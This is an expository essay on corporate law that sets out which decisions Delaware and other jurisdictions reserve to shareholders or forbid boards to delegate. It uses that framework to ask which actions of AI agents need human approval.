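# Decisions reserved to boards and shareholders, and what they suggest for limits on AI agents

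## How a company divides decisions among shareholders, directors and managers

A company is a legal person that many people can own while a few of them, or a few outsiders, run it. The owners, called shareholders (or stockholders in American statutes), elect a board of directors, and the board appoints managers to run the business from day to day. Under company law, managers and directors make nearly all decisions, but a few, such as merging or winding up the company, also need the shareholders' consent. People who hand tasks to AI systems now face a similar problem of dividing up decisions, and company law is one place to look for a model.

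Much of the American law on the subject comes from Delaware, a small state that is a leading jurisdiction of incorporation.

### The three levels

Take a chain of forty bakeries that a thousand people own through a million shares. The shareholders supply the money and lose it if the chain fails. What they get in return, besides a claim on the profits, is mainly a vote. Under section 141(k), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the holders of a majority of the shares can remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. (There are exceptions. Where directors serve staggered terms, for instance, shareholders need a cause unless the company's founding document provides otherwise.)

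Directors hold their power as a group, so one director of the bakery chain cannot sign a lease for it just because she is a director. The board acts by a majority vote of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum, or by the consent of every director without a meeting. Each director must be a natural person, so neither another company nor a piece of software can serve as one.

A company's managers are its officers, who rank below the board. They are the chief executive, the finance chief and anyone else the bylaws or the board provide for. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to its company law, explains that the board hires and fires the senior officers.

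### Why owners delegate, and what it costs them

Delegation lets shareholders own a business without running it. If a bakery has a thousand shareholders, they cannot meet every morning to set the price of a loaf. Most of them know nothing about baking and bought their shares expecting others to do the work.

The person running the company may want something different from its shareholders. Suppose the chief executive's pay rises with the number of shops. A forty-first bakery would lose $200,000 a year and add $20,000 to his salary. He has the sales forecasts, but the shareholders will see only a line in next year's accounts. If they hold equal stakes, the bad shop costs each of them about $200 a year, too little to justify a day spent going through the figures, so probably nobody does it. This can happen even if the chief executive is honest, because he may well persuade himself that the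 shop will make a profit.

Economists call this the agency problem, or principal-agent problem. The agent acts on behalf of the principal, who may be a person or a body. In the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies this literature to AI and separates several strands of the problem, including information asymmetry, discretionary authority and loyalty. All three are present in the bakery example, where the chief executive knows more than the owners, has room to choose, and has interests that differ from theirs.

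Kolt examines the conventional remedies of incentive design, monitoring and enforcement. The shareholders could tie the chief executive's pay to profits instead of the number of shops, send in auditors, or sue him afterwards. These remedies all leave the decision to him and try to improve how he makes it. An approval requirement instead prevents him from completing the act until someone else agrees. It also adds more delay to each decision and takes up more of the attention of people who know less than he does, so no company could require approval for everything.

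### The board's power as the default

Under Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code, the business and affairs of a corporation "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". The words "under the direction of" matter in practice because a board that meets a few times a year cannot manage a chain of forty bakeries itself. It can set the direction, leave the rest to officers, and rely in good faith on what they report.

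The board's power is a default that applies unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter is the document that the founders file with the state to form the company. Delaware calls it the certificate of incorporation, and some other places call it the articles. Under section 102, in the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, the charter must give the company's name, purposes and authorised shares, among other things. It may also define or limit the powers of the directors and the shareholders, and require a larger majority than the statute does for any corporate action. A company can therefore divide decisions differently, provided the result is lawful.

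Under this default rule, a shareholder vote on a business decision does not bind the directors. If holders of 60% of the bakery shares vote that the chain should stop selling rye bread, the directors would be unwise to ignore the vote, but they do not have to follow it. According to Open Casebook, a free collection of law-school teaching materials, only the board has authority to manage the company, and every American state has an equivalent of section 141. Canada has a similar division. Shareholders there elect the directors and approve certain fundamental changes, but have no right to approve the vast majority of business decisions, according to Gingrich, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*.

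Even a buyer who owns most of a company's shares needs the board's agreement to merge with it. Open Casebook's *M&A* chapter describes the usual sequence in a hostile takeover, when a board opposes a merger. The buyer offers to purchase shares from all the shareholders, acquires a majority, uses the votes to replace the board, and then gets a merger agreement from the new directors.

A majority of shareholders cannot give the board instructions, partly because directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and all its shareholders, including the minority. A board that only carried out the majority's orders could not meet those obligations, and the majority would be exercising power without the duties that normally come with it. In Canada, if all the shareholders sign an agreement that takes authority away from the directors, the related duties and liabilities pass to the shareholders,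 as Gingrich and colleagues explain. Similarly, in Delaware, whoever receives the board's powers under a charter also takes on the related duties.

Courts also defer to directors. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court will not second-guess a decision that turns out badly, so long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest and they acted with due care and in good faith. On those facts, a shareholder who thinks the forty-first bakery was a stupid idea has no case and can only vote for other directors or sell his shares.

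"Agent" is a slightly awkward word for a director. The practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) calls directors agents for the stockholders, and economists do the same. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of agency law, defines an agent as someone who acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Shareholders do not control directors in that sense, so a director is an agent in the economist's looser sense of acting for others.

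### Two keys for fundamental changes

The default does not apply to a small class of decisions. The company statute requires a shareholder vote on fundamental changes, such as a merger, a charter amendment or a dissolution. Usually, both the board and the shareholders must approve the change.

Mergers show the steps most clearly. Under section 251, in the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* subchapter, the board adopts a resolution approving a merger agreement and declaring it advisable. The company then sends the agreement, or a summary of it, to the shareholders at least 20 days before a meeting, where they can vote for or against it but cannot redraft its terms.

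The threshold is a majority of the outstanding shares entitled to vote, which is harder to reach than a majority of the votes cast. Suppose holders of 700,000 of the bakery chain's million shares vote, with 480,000 shares in favor. The merger fails despite receiving 69% of the votes cast, because it needed 500,001 shares in favor. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no. The other company normally needs approval from its own board and shareholders too, so an ordinary merger takes four approvals.

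Charter amendments follow the same order under section 242 of the Delaware Code, in the subchapter *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*. The board first adopts a resolution, and the shareholders then vote on it. In *Williams v. Geier*, Chief Justice Veasey of the Delaware Supreme Court considered such an amendment. The board of Cincinnati Milacron had recommended "tenure voting", under which a share's votes depend on how long its owner has held it. The shareholders approved the change, and a minority shareholder then sued over its validity.

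Neither the board nor the shareholders can normally act alone. Shareholders cannot start a merger, and a board that has signed a merger agreement cannot complete it without their approval. Shareholders can therefore veto a deal but cannot order one. Under section 271 in the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* subchapter, the board can drop a sale of the company's assets even after shareholders approve it, subject to any contract rights the buyer has. It can also abandon a charter amendment, dissolution or merger if the resolution or agreement reserved that right. But the board cannot use the shareholders' consent for a different deal. Once shareholders have adopted a merger agreement, the boards may not change what shareholders will receive for their shares without asking for their approval again.

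There are exceptions. The board alone can approve some mergers that barely affect the company's own shareholders, and the shareholders can dissolve the company without the directors if every shareholder entitled to vote consents in writing.

Requiring approval from both the board and the shareholders also offers less protection when one person has strong influence over both. Justia's case summary of *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc* concerns a Delaware company whose board recommended turning it into a Nevada corporation. The move still needed a shareholder vote, but the chief executive controlled about 49% of the voting power, so it was likely to get a majority.

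A majority vote binds the shareholders who voted no. In certain mergers, though, a dissenting shareholder has a right called appraisal, which is the right to be paid the fair value of its shares as a court determines it. In Delaware the shareholder must demand appraisal in writing before the vote, must not vote in favour, and must hold the shares until the merger takes effect. The court then values the shares without any gain that comes from the merger. If the bakery merger pays $45 a share and the court finds that the shares were worth $50 without it, the dissenter gets $50 plus interest. If the court finds $42, the dissenter gets $42, so a shareholder who seeks appraisal risks getting less than the merger price.

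Shareholders have an appraisal right in only some transactions. Holders of shares listed on a stock exchange generally have no appraisal right when a merger gives them only other listed shares, but they do have one when it forces them to take cash. In Delaware, shareholders vote on a sale of all the company's assets but have no appraisal right unless the charter grants one.

### Reserved decisions and non-delegable decisions

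A reserved decision is one that an agent may not take without the approval of a named person or body above it. A non-delegable decision is one that its holder may not pass down to anyone else. The two limits are easily confused, but they have different purposes. Reserving a decision protects those above the agent by giving them a say, while a ban on delegation is there to ensure that the people meant to consider a question do so themselves.

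Delaware's rules on board committees are the clearest example of a ban on delegation. A board can form committees of one or more directors and, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* page, delegate almost all of its authority to them. But under section 141(c)(2) of the Delaware Code, which governs companies formed since July 1996, a committee may not adopt, amend or repeal a bylaw. It also may not approve, or recommend to shareholders, any matter that the statute requires shareholders to approve, except the election or removal of directors.

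A merger therefore falls under both limits at once. The bakery chain's board needs the shareholders' approval, and it must adopt the merger agreement as a full board, without leaving that step to a committee of two. The limits also occur separately:

| Decision at the bakery chain | Reserved? | Non-delegable? |
|---|---|---|
| Merging with a rival | Yes: the board needs the shareholders' approval | Yes: the full board must act |
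| Changing a bylaw, where the charter lets the board do so | No: the board can act without the shareholders | Yes: a committee cannot do it |
| Signing a ten-year lease, where the board has told managers to ask first | Yes: the managers need the board's approval | No: the board can let a committee give it |
| Setting the price of a loaf | No | No |

The lease shows that decisions are reserved at every level. Statutes protect shareholders from the board by reserving some decisions to them, but a board that wants a say over its managers' decisions has to write that rule itself.

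### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions for a principal with little step-by-step direction. Kolt compares agents to autopilots, and language models that only produce text on request to copilots. His opening example is Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025. It used a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, and could order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights. Ordering groceries spends the user's money, and booking a flight can commit the user to the airline's terms.

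Larger assignments are harder to supervise. Kolt discusses a test that the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed, in which a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user leaves almost every decision to the agent, which might have to choose suppliers, sign contracts, borrow, or delegate some of the work to other agents, human or artificial. Kolt asks whether the agent must periodically seek the user's consent and, if so, in which circumstances and how often.

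The user of an AI agent is roughly in the shareholders' position, with money at risk and little view of the daily work, and the agent is in the managers' position. A private user has no equivalent of the board unless they take on that job too. Both kinds of limit can apply here. If the agent must ask before it borrows money, borrowing is a reserved decision. If the user must answer in person, and may not have a second AI system click "approve", the approval is non-delegable.

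An AI agent saves its user little work if it asks about every purchase, but if it never asks, it could commit the whole $100,000 before the user looks. The question is which of the agent's decisions should need a human's approval, and whether the principles that determine a company's reserved decisions also identify the right ones for an agent.

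## What makes a decision one that managers may not take alone

The Delaware statute gives no reason for requiring shareholders' consent to fundamental changes but not to other decisions. Lawyers and economists have proposed several, and one way to compare them is to ask which would have predicted the rule.

Suppose that the bakery chain has assets worth $60 million, and that its board is considering six decisions:

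1. merging into a rival, with the shareholders receiving cash for their shares
2. amending one clause of the charter, so that directors serve staggered three-year terms instead of standing for election every year
3. selling all forty bakeries
4. dissolving the company, paying its debts and handing what is left to the shareholders
5. buying a company larger than itself for $80 million in cash, most of it borrowed
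6. building a bread factory for $30 million, which is half the value of its assets

In Delaware, the first four decisions need a shareholder vote and the last two do not. This looks odd, because the purchase or the factory could bankrupt the chain, while the new clause costs almost nothing.

### Size

The simplest explanation is that owners should decide whatever is large relative to the company. This makes some sense, since the loss-making forty-first bakery was too small for any shareholder to look into, but a worthless factory would cost each of a thousand equal shareholders $30,000.

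Size does not explain which decisions need a shareholder vote. Open Casebook describes acquisitions as the most important event in the life of most corporations, and as routine only when the buyer is much larger than the company it buys. That is as much a reason to require a vote on the $80 million purchase as on the merger, but Delaware requires one only for the merger. The one-clause amendment needs a vote however little money is involved.

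Whether a buyer's shareholders vote on a purchase can depend more on the form of payment than on the amount. Open Casebook's *Mergers & Acquisitions* explains that a buyer can pay in cash, shares or a mixture. The New York Stock Exchange requires a shareholder vote before a listed company issues new shares in certain cases, including issues of 20% or more. If the chain were listed there, its shareholders would vote if it paid for its purchase with that many new shares, but not if it borrowed the same amount from a bank, although the debt might well be more dangerous.

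### The terms of the investment

Issuing new shares, unlike borrowing, dilutes existing shareholders' votes and their claim on profits. Perhaps, then, investors should decide on changes to the terms on which they invested. *Fundamental Corporate Changes, Minority Shareholders, and Business Purposes* (Carney, 1980) defines fundamental changes along these lines, as alterations that require a charter amendment and therefore the consent of the shareholders as parties to the contract that the charter represents.

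*The Case for Increasing Shareholder Power* (Bebchuk 2005) calls changes to the charter or to the state of incorporation "rules-of-the-game" decisions. Adopting a staggered-terms clause is one example. If a third of the directors stand for election each year, shareholders who want a new board must win two annual elections in a row. A board that could adopt the clause by itself would be protecting its own seats, and it would make every later decision with less fear of removal.

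This principle is a much better guide than size to which decisions managers may not take alone. The merger cancels the shares and the dissolution ends the contract, while the factory and the cash purchase change neither the charter nor the shares.

The sale of all forty bakeries is harder to explain by this principle. Afterwards the shareholders hold the same shares in a company with the same charter, but the company has cash instead of bakeries. A supporter of the principle could reply that people invested in a bakery business and no longer have one. By that reasoning, though, they should also vote if the chain spends $80 million on a steel mill, and Delaware does not require that.

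### Managers' own interests

The law professor Melvin Eisenberg defended shareholder votes on what he called structural decisions, first in a 1969 article and then in the book he made from it, *The Structure of the Corporation* (1976). He was arguing against Bayless Manning, who had sketched a company whose shareholders did not vote at all. They could sell their shares in an efficient market, and full disclosure would keep them informed. A public agency would supervise managers' conflicts of interest, and courts would continue to defer to honest business judgments.

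According to Soderquist's 1977 review of the book, Eisenberg argued that Manning's model needs two assumptions. One is that shareholders in public companies neither want nor expect to vote on structural decisions. The other is that managers, left alone, would generally make those decisions without regard to their own interests.

Eisenberg rejected both assumptions. He challenged the first with figures on who owned American companies. About 1.63 million corporations had fewer than eleven shareholders, and only about 600 had more than 10,000. Even in the largest companies, financial institutions held a very large proportion of the shares. He reasoned that investors with so much at stake expect a say. Soderquist disagreed because he thought professional investors who disliked a company's management would sell their shares. He also noted that Eisenberg had found few examples of institutions voting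 against managers. These facts are now half a century old, so they are weak evidence of what investors expect today.

Soderquist accepted the point about self-interest but added that Manning had never believed managers to be impartial either. Manning wanted a public agency to deal with the problem. So a conflict of interest is a reason for someone other than the manager to check a decision, but we need a further argument to show that shareholders should be the ones to check it.

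Managers also have a personal stake in decisions well beyond the four on Delaware's list. A chief executive whose pay rises with the number of shops has a reason to buy the larger company and to build the factory. Bebchuk (2003), in *The Case for Empowering Shareholders*, covers this kind of empire building when discussing "scaling-down" decisions, which shrink a company by paying out cash or assets to shareholders. Managers may prefer to keep the money and expand. Yet in Delaware the board alone decides on dividends, and courts treat that choice as ordinary business.

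Even for mergers, the shareholders' veto does not quite address the conflict of interest. Bebchuk worries that managers turn down good offers because a merger would end their control, and shareholders cannot use a veto to accept an offer that managers have refused.

Kraakman, Armour and colleagues (2017), in *The Anatomy of Corporate Law*, combine this principle with the previous one. They treat fundamental changes as changes in the relationship among the firm's participants, which is close to the idea of altered terms, and they examine charter amendments partly as a conflict between managers and shareholders. They cover deals between a company and its own insiders in a separate chapter, where a shareholder vote is only one of several remedies. This division seems sensible, because a conflict strengthens the case for a vote when a decision also changes the investors' position, but requiring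 a vote for every conflict would send far too many decisions to shareholders.

### Decisions that end the relationship

Managers have a personal stake in decisions about factories as well as mergers, but the law leaves the factory decisions to them. One explanation is that they must live with the results. If the factory loses money, the directors face the shareholders at the next election, and the chief executive has to explain the loss to the board, to lenders and perhaps to a future employer.

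A merger removes some of that pressure. Suppose the chief executive sells the chain for $5 a share too little and leaves with a generous payment. The shareholders have their cash and no longer elect the directors. Managers of an acquired company usually leave after the acquisition, as Open Casebook notes, so the prospect of re-election or another year in the job does little to restrain them. Shareholders who want a check on the sale need it before the sale is completed.

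Bebchuk's "game-ending" decisions are mergers, sales of all the assets and dissolutions, which end the company or its business. He compares running a company to driving to answer the objection that shareholders who intervene will make its policy inconsistent. A passenger who keeps telling the driver where to turn may do harm, but an owner who decides to sell the car is not interfering with the driving.

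The principle fits five of the six cases. It does not fit the charter amendment, because the company and its directors carry on afterward. It can partly explain the staggered-terms clause, because longer terms weaken the elections that would otherwise restrain directors. But an amendment that changes only the company's stated purposes also needs a vote, even though it does not weaken elections.

Mergers also pose a difficulty, because the shareholders of the surviving company normally vote too, even though their company continues and may keep the same board.

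### Decisions that resemble buying or selling shares

A shareholder may know nothing about ovens but still have practice in deciding whether to sell a share at a given price. Voting on a cash merger is nearly the same decision, because the shareholder must judge whether $45 now is worth more than keeping the share. Deciding on the factory, however, requires forecasting demand for bread, estimating building costs and judging whether the managers can run it.

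Like the other principles, this one is a reason to protect shareholders, but it also gives some reason to expect them to decide well. It fits an argument in *The Case for Limited Shareholder Voting Rights* (Bainbridge, 2006), which draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow distinguished decisions by consensus, which take little effort when everyone has the same information and interests, from decisions by authority, which groups adopt when their members' information or interests differ.

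Bainbridge imagines a firm with 5,000 employee-shareholders. The managers know the business as a whole, the line workers know the shop floor, and keeping everybody equally informed would cost a great deal. No single vote is likely to change the result, so each member has little reason to study the question. If the owners and the employees are separate groups, their interests differ as well. On this view, if shareholders are to vote on anything, it should be on questions where they need little inside knowledge and want much the same thing, as is nearly the case with a cash price per share.

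But shareholders could answer other questions just as easily. In a 2007 article from the Cato Institute, Lynn Stout gives the examples of firing the chief executive and paying a special dividend. Shareholders could quickly inform themselves about both, but the default rules don't give them a direct vote on either. The purchase of the larger company is another awkward case, because professional investors judge every day whether companies are worth their price. And a vote on directors' terms of office is not much like buying or selling anything.

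### The principles against the six cases

Irreversibility is another possible criterion, but it fits the examples imperfectly. A person might reasonably want a second opinion before doing something that nobody can undo, such as a merger, a sale of the whole business or a dissolution. But building the factory is also irreversible, since the company can't recover the money spent on a half-built one. The charter clause is reversible if the board and the shareholders agree to change it back. The purchase falls in between, because the chain could resell the company, probably at a loss.

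The table shows what each principle would predict on its own.

| | Merger | Charter clause | Sale of all assets | Dissolution | Cash purchase | Factory | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware rule | Vote | Vote | Vote | Vote | No vote | No vote | |
| Size | Vote | No vote | Vote | Vote | Vote | Vote | 3 |
| Changed terms | Vote | Vote | Unclear | Vote | No vote | No vote | 5 |
| Conflict of interest | Vote | Vote | Vote | Vote | Vote | Vote | 4 |
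| End of the relationship | Vote | No vote | Vote | Vote | No vote | No vote | 5 |
| Investor's kind of choice | Vote | No vote | Vote | Vote | Vote | No vote | 4 |
| Irreversibility | Vote | No vote | Vote | Vote | Unclear | Vote | 3 |

Some of these entries are debatable. For example, the conflict principle would predict "no vote" rather than "vote" for a charter amendment that didn't benefit the directors. The principle's four correct predictions are also weak evidence for it, because it predicts a vote in every case.

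The two best principles fail on different cases, so combining them gives the right answer in all six. Under the combined rule, shareholders vote whenever a decision changes the terms of their investment or ends the business they invested in. This rule can also explain the exception that lets a board alone approve some mergers that barely affect its own shareholders.

### Who approves the factory

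Although the shareholders do not vote on the factory, the chief executive does not necessarily decide on it alone. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps: initiating a proposal, ratifying it, implementing it, and monitoring the result. They call initiation and implementation decision management, and ratification and monitoring decision control.

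In the bakery chain, the chief executive might propose the factory and later build it, while the board approves the budget and checks the costs. Fama and Jensen contend that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the main financial risk survive partly because they give these two pairs of steps to different people. The person who wants the factory then cannot also judge whether it is a good idea.

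Size is a good reason to move a decision up one level, from the managers to the board. A board will probably let managers replace an oven but ask to approve anything that costs $30 million. In a merger, the board itself adopts the proposal, so if anyone is to ratify that decision, it has to be someone above the board.

But the same could be said of the $80 million purchase, which a board may also plan and adopt. Fama and Jensen's theory explains why different people should propose and approve a decision, but not why the merger needs shareholder approval when the purchase needs only the board's.

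### A remnant of the unanimity rule

A less flattering explanation of the list is that nobody chose it on principle. According to *The Control and Conflict of Interest Voting Systems* (Dallas, 1992), American law treated a company rather like a partnership for much of the nineteenth century. A majority of the shareholders could direct its general policy within its original purposes, but a fundamental change needed the consent of every shareholder. Such changes included selling all the assets, merging, dissolving the company, and altering in any way the nature or extent of the business set out in the charter.

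*Stevens v. Rutland & Burlington Railroad*, a Vermont case of 1851, concerned a plan to extend a railway beyond its original terminus. A single dissenting shareholder could have a court stop this kind of change, even if the majority and the state legislature had both authorised it. Courts also released people from promises to buy shares if the company made such a change without their consent.

Under that rule, the owner of one share in the bakery chain could block a merger that the other 999 shareholders wanted, or demand a high price for agreeing. State legislatures wanted companies to grow, and by the end of the century majority rule had replaced unanimity. One legal obstacle was the *Dartmouth College* case of 1819, in which the United States Supreme Court treated a charter as a contract that a state could not alter on its own. Justice Story suggested in the same case that a state could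 reserve the power to amend a charter when it granted one, and Carney reports that nearly every state went on to do so. Courts then relied on the reserved power to treat shareholders as having consented to later changes, whether or not they had.

Today's vote is therefore a weakened form of an earlier right. It still protects shareholders as a group from the board, but no longer protects each shareholder from the others. Carney points out that the majority also gained the power to squeeze out the minority through deals with itself. For instance, a majority shareholder could merge the company into another that it owned and pay the other shareholders to leave.

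The historical explanation also fits all six cases. The four decisions that need a vote have counterparts on the old list. Neither the purchase nor the factory departs from the charter, since a modern Delaware charter can allow any lawful business.

Dallas thinks the reasons for the list no longer hold. Lawyers usually defend it as covering fundamental changes, but she objects that a company's economic, operational and control structures can all change without a vote. She would base the list on shifts in control and conflicts of interest instead. She also finds little historical basis for reading the old statutes as limits on shareholders' other powers. When legislatures required a majority vote for a merger, they were replacing a requirement of unanimity, not deciding that shareholders should have no say in anything else.

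Soderquist would keep the votes because shareholders already have them and abolishing them would cost too much, which fits this history rather well.

### A short list, and only a veto

Bainbridge doubts that the list matters much. He writes that shareholders of a public company may approve or reject "only a very few board actions", and that they have almost no power to initiate action themselves. The only formal exceptions are electing directors and amending the bylaws, and even in an election the existing board normally nominates the only candidates. He concludes that these rights are so weak that they scarcely count as part of corporate governance. He approves of this, since he thinks American companies have done well because owners leave decisions to the board.

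Bebchuk describes the law in much the same way and wants to change it. He argues that when shareholders have only a veto, the board chooses which proposals they see. Suppose the bakery shares are worth $40 and two rivals want to buy the chain, one at $45 with the chief executive keeping his job, the other at $48 without him. The board submits only the $45 offer. The shareholders approve it because $45 is better than $40, and they never vote on the $48 offer. Bebchuk proposes in both the 2005 article and *Letting Shareholders Set the Rules* (2006) that shareholders be able to initiate changes to the charter and the state of incorporation.

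British law shows that the American arrangement is a choice. As Bebchuk described it in 2003, shareholders could give the directors binding instructions by a special resolution, which needed 75% of the votes cast. With that majority, the bakery's owners could have ordered an end to rye bread. Britain also had large public companies with many scattered shareholders, so dispersed ownership alone does not force a company to limit its shareholders to a short list of vetoes.

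Bainbridge's objection leaves room for a principle behind the list, but it changes what the principle has to explain. If boards decide nearly everything, and for good reasons, then a decision's importance is not enough to justify a shareholder vote. There must be a reason why leaving that particular decision to the board works badly. The joint rule from the table explains this fairly well. A board that builds a bad factory still answers to its shareholders afterwards, under the rules they agreed to. But a charter amendment can change those rules, and a merger or dissolution can leave no shareholders to answer to.

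That is a reason to take the joint rule seriously, but it does not prove the rule. Its two principles were combined after the answers were known, and the old unanimity rule predicts the same six answers without any theory of good governance. Delaware's list therefore cannot show which rule is right. Lists that investors draw up for themselves, without inheriting a nineteenth-century rule, would be better evidence.

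## The decisions that company statutes reserve, and how large a sale must be

Each of Delaware's four reserved decisions has its own section in the statute, with a required vote and some exemptions. The exemptions help test the idea that shareholders vote when a decision changes the terms of their investment or ends the business. If the idea is right, most exempt decisions should do neither.

### Charter amendments

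Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, a charter amendment normally needs a majority of the outstanding shares, but sometimes it needs a second majority. Suppose the bakery chain has issued preferred shares, which carry a fixed dividend, and the board wants to cut that dividend. The holders of a majority of the preferred shares must then agree as a separate class, even if the charter gives them no other votes. Otherwise the ordinary shareholders could vote to cut the preferred dividend for their own benefit.

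The statute also protects higher voting thresholds that a company sets for itself. If the chain's charter requires an 80% vote for a merger, only an 80% vote can remove that clause, so a bare majority can't remove it first and then approve the merger.

A board can make some amendments without a shareholder vote, such as changing the company's name. If the company has only one class of shares, the board can also split each share into two, because every shareholder keeps the same fraction of the company.

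A listed company can change the number of shares it may issue if the votes in favour exceed the votes against. The vote of 480,000 to 220,000 that was too small for the bakery merger would be enough for this change. The lower threshold mainly helps companies with many small shareholders who never vote.

In *Salama v. Simon* (2024), a shareholder argued that his company could not use the lighter vote because its charter required a majority of the voting power of all outstanding shares. The legislature has since provided that, from August 2026, clauses of this general type preserve the heavier vote only if they expressly opt out of the lighter one or require more than the usual majority.

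### Mergers

Section 251(f) of the Delaware Code is the exemption that matters most to buyers. Suppose the bakery chain absorbs a smaller rival. The chain's shareholders do not vote if its charter and existing shares stay the same and it issues new shares equal to no more than 20% of those already outstanding. With a million shares outstanding, it could issue up to 200,000 new ones. The rival's shareholders still vote, because they are giving up their shares.

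The 20% limit concerns dilution, so the size of the rival does not matter if the chain pays in cash.

Section 251(g) lets a board put a new holding company above the existing company without a shareholder vote. Shareholders swap their shares for identical shares in the holding company, which has the same directors and essentially the same charter. To prevent boards from using this to move the business down a level, out of the shareholders' reach, the old company's charter must provide that any action that needs its shareholders' approval also needs the approval of the holding company's shareholders.

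Two further exemptions cover mergers in which the result of a shareholder vote is already certain. Under section 253, a parent that owns at least 90% of each voting class of a subsidiary's shares can merge with it by a resolution of the parent's board. The subsidiary's remaining shareholders get appraisal instead of a vote. If the parent merges into the subsidiary, however, the parent's shareholders must approve.

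Section 251(h) applies when a buyer offers to purchase all the shares of a listed or widely held company before merging with it. If the buyer ends up with enough shares to win a merger vote, the shareholders have in effect already voted by selling, and the merger can go ahead without a formal vote. Shareholders who did not sell receive the same price as those who did.

### Sales of assets, and dissolution

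Section 271 of the Delaware Code requires holders of a majority of the outstanding shares to approve a sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets. The threshold varies by state. Illinois requires two-thirds, although a company's articles can lower that to a majority (Garmisa, 2021).

A transfer to a wholly owned subsidiary is exempt from the shareholder vote because the shareholders still own everything indirectly. A mortgage is also exempt, so the bakery chain's board can pledge all forty bakeries to a bank without a shareholder vote unless the charter requires one.

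In *Stream TV Networks v. SeeCubic*, an insolvent company defaulted and transferred its assets to its secured creditors, the lenders to whom it had pledged them. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, held in 2020 that shareholders did not need to approve the transfer. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, as the law firm Stradley Ronon explains in *Shareholder Approval Is Required Under Delaware Law*. The legislature then wrote a narrower exemption into section 272, and that exemption has applied since August 2023.

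Under that exemption, a secured creditor can enforce its rights without a shareholder vote. The board can also agree to a different transfer that reduces the secured debt, provided the assets are worth no more than the debt the transfer cancels. If the bakeries are worth $30 million and secure a $40 million loan, the shareholders have no value left in the bakeries for a vote to protect.

Under section 275, a dissolution requires a resolution by a majority of the whole board, not just of the directors who attend, and then approval by a majority of the outstanding shares. Before a company has issued any shares, its founders or directors can dissolve it themselves because there are no shareholders to vote. In a joint venture with two equal owners, neither has a majority, so a special rule lets either one ask the court to end the venture if they cannot agree on whether to continue.

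Canada's list is close to Delaware's. According to Gingrich and colleagues, it includes amendments to the articles, mergers, dissolution and transactions involving substantially all the assets, but it also includes changes to the bylaws and moving the company to another corporations statute.

Most of these exemptions fit the idea being tested. A share split or a small share issue leaves investors with nearly the same terms, and the result of a merger with a 90% subsidiary is certain. The mortgage exemption is harder to explain, because a board can borrow against every bakery, default, and lose the whole business without a shareholder vote at either stage. Legislators may have thought that companies borrow too often to hold a vote each time, but that is an argument about convenience.

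### Decisions that a board must keep

Section 141(c) of the Delaware Code contains two lists of decisions that a board may not delegate to a committee of directors.

The older list applies to companies formed before July 1996, unless they choose the newer one. Under the older list, a board committee may not amend the charter or bylaws, adopt a merger agreement, or recommend a dissolution or a sale of substantially all the assets. A committee may declare a dividend or issue shares only if the board's resolution, the bylaws or the charter expressly allows it.

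The newer list replaces most of this with a cross-reference to whatever the statute sends to shareholders, so it stays up to date. If the legislature added a fifth reserved decision, committees would lose the power to handle it even if section 141 were not amended. But the list no longer gives special protection to decisions that never go to shareholders, such as paying a dividend.

Switzerland starts from the board's job instead of the shareholders' votes. In article 716a, *Non-transferable duties*, the Swiss Code of Obligations lists duties that a board cannot give away. The Swiss SME Portal's *Obligations of the board of directors*, a government guide for small companies, counts eight:

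1. directing the company at the highest level and issuing the necessary instructions
2. determining how the company is organised
3. organising its accounts, financial audits and financial planning
4. appointing and dismissing the managers
5. supervising them, including their compliance with the law
6. preparing the management report and the shareholders' meeting, and carrying out the meeting's decisions
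7. going to court if the company is insolvent or over-indebted
8. preparing the pay report, if the company is listed

The list includes no transactions or amounts of money. A Swiss board can delegate the management of the company, and generally does, but it cannot delegate choosing the managers or supervising them. A Swiss lawyer might still argue that a project as large as the bread factory is part of the company's overall direction.

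The board may have committees or single directors prepare its resolutions, carry them out and monitor transactions, as long as they report back properly, but it must pass the resolutions itself. This is close to Fama and Jensen's division of a decision into steps, with ratification as the step the board must keep. According to the guide, directors who cause damage by failing in the listed duties are jointly liable for it, and each can owe the full amount.

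British listed companies commonly write their own list, called a schedule of matters reserved to the board. It usually covers strategy, the annual budget, the accounts, dividends, changes to the capital structure, and contracts or capital spending above a stated amount. That last item would cover the bread factory, which the earlier lists do not. Managers need the board's approval for anything on the schedule, but the board can rewrite the schedule, which a Swiss board cannot do with article 716a.

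### What "substantially all" means

Three of the four decisions that Delaware reserves for a shareholder vote are easy to recognise, because mergers, dissolutions and charter amendments each need a formal filing with the state. The fourth, a sale of assets, may need only a contract. Companies sell assets all the time, so somebody has to decide when a sale is large enough to require a vote.

The legislature added the words "substantially all" to the statute in 1967 so that a company could not avoid the vote by keeping a small amount of property it did not need. This suggests a narrow meaning, and Vice Chancellor Strine (2004), in *Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger International, Inc.*, proposed "essentially everything" as a fair equivalent. But by then courts had been using a looser test for thirty years.

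The test comes from Chancellor Quillen (1974), in *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc*. Signal began in the oil business in 1922 and later bought, among other things, a truck maker and an aerospace company. In December 1973 its board agreed to sell the oil business to Burmah Oil for more than $480 million. Louis Gimbel, who belonged to a group with 12% of the shares, sued because the shareholders had not voted.

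The oil business had about 26% of Signal's assets and 41% of its net worth, but it produced only about 15% of revenue and earnings. Gimbel's expert valued its properties at $761 million, far more than their book value. Even at that value, they made up less than half of Signal's total assets.

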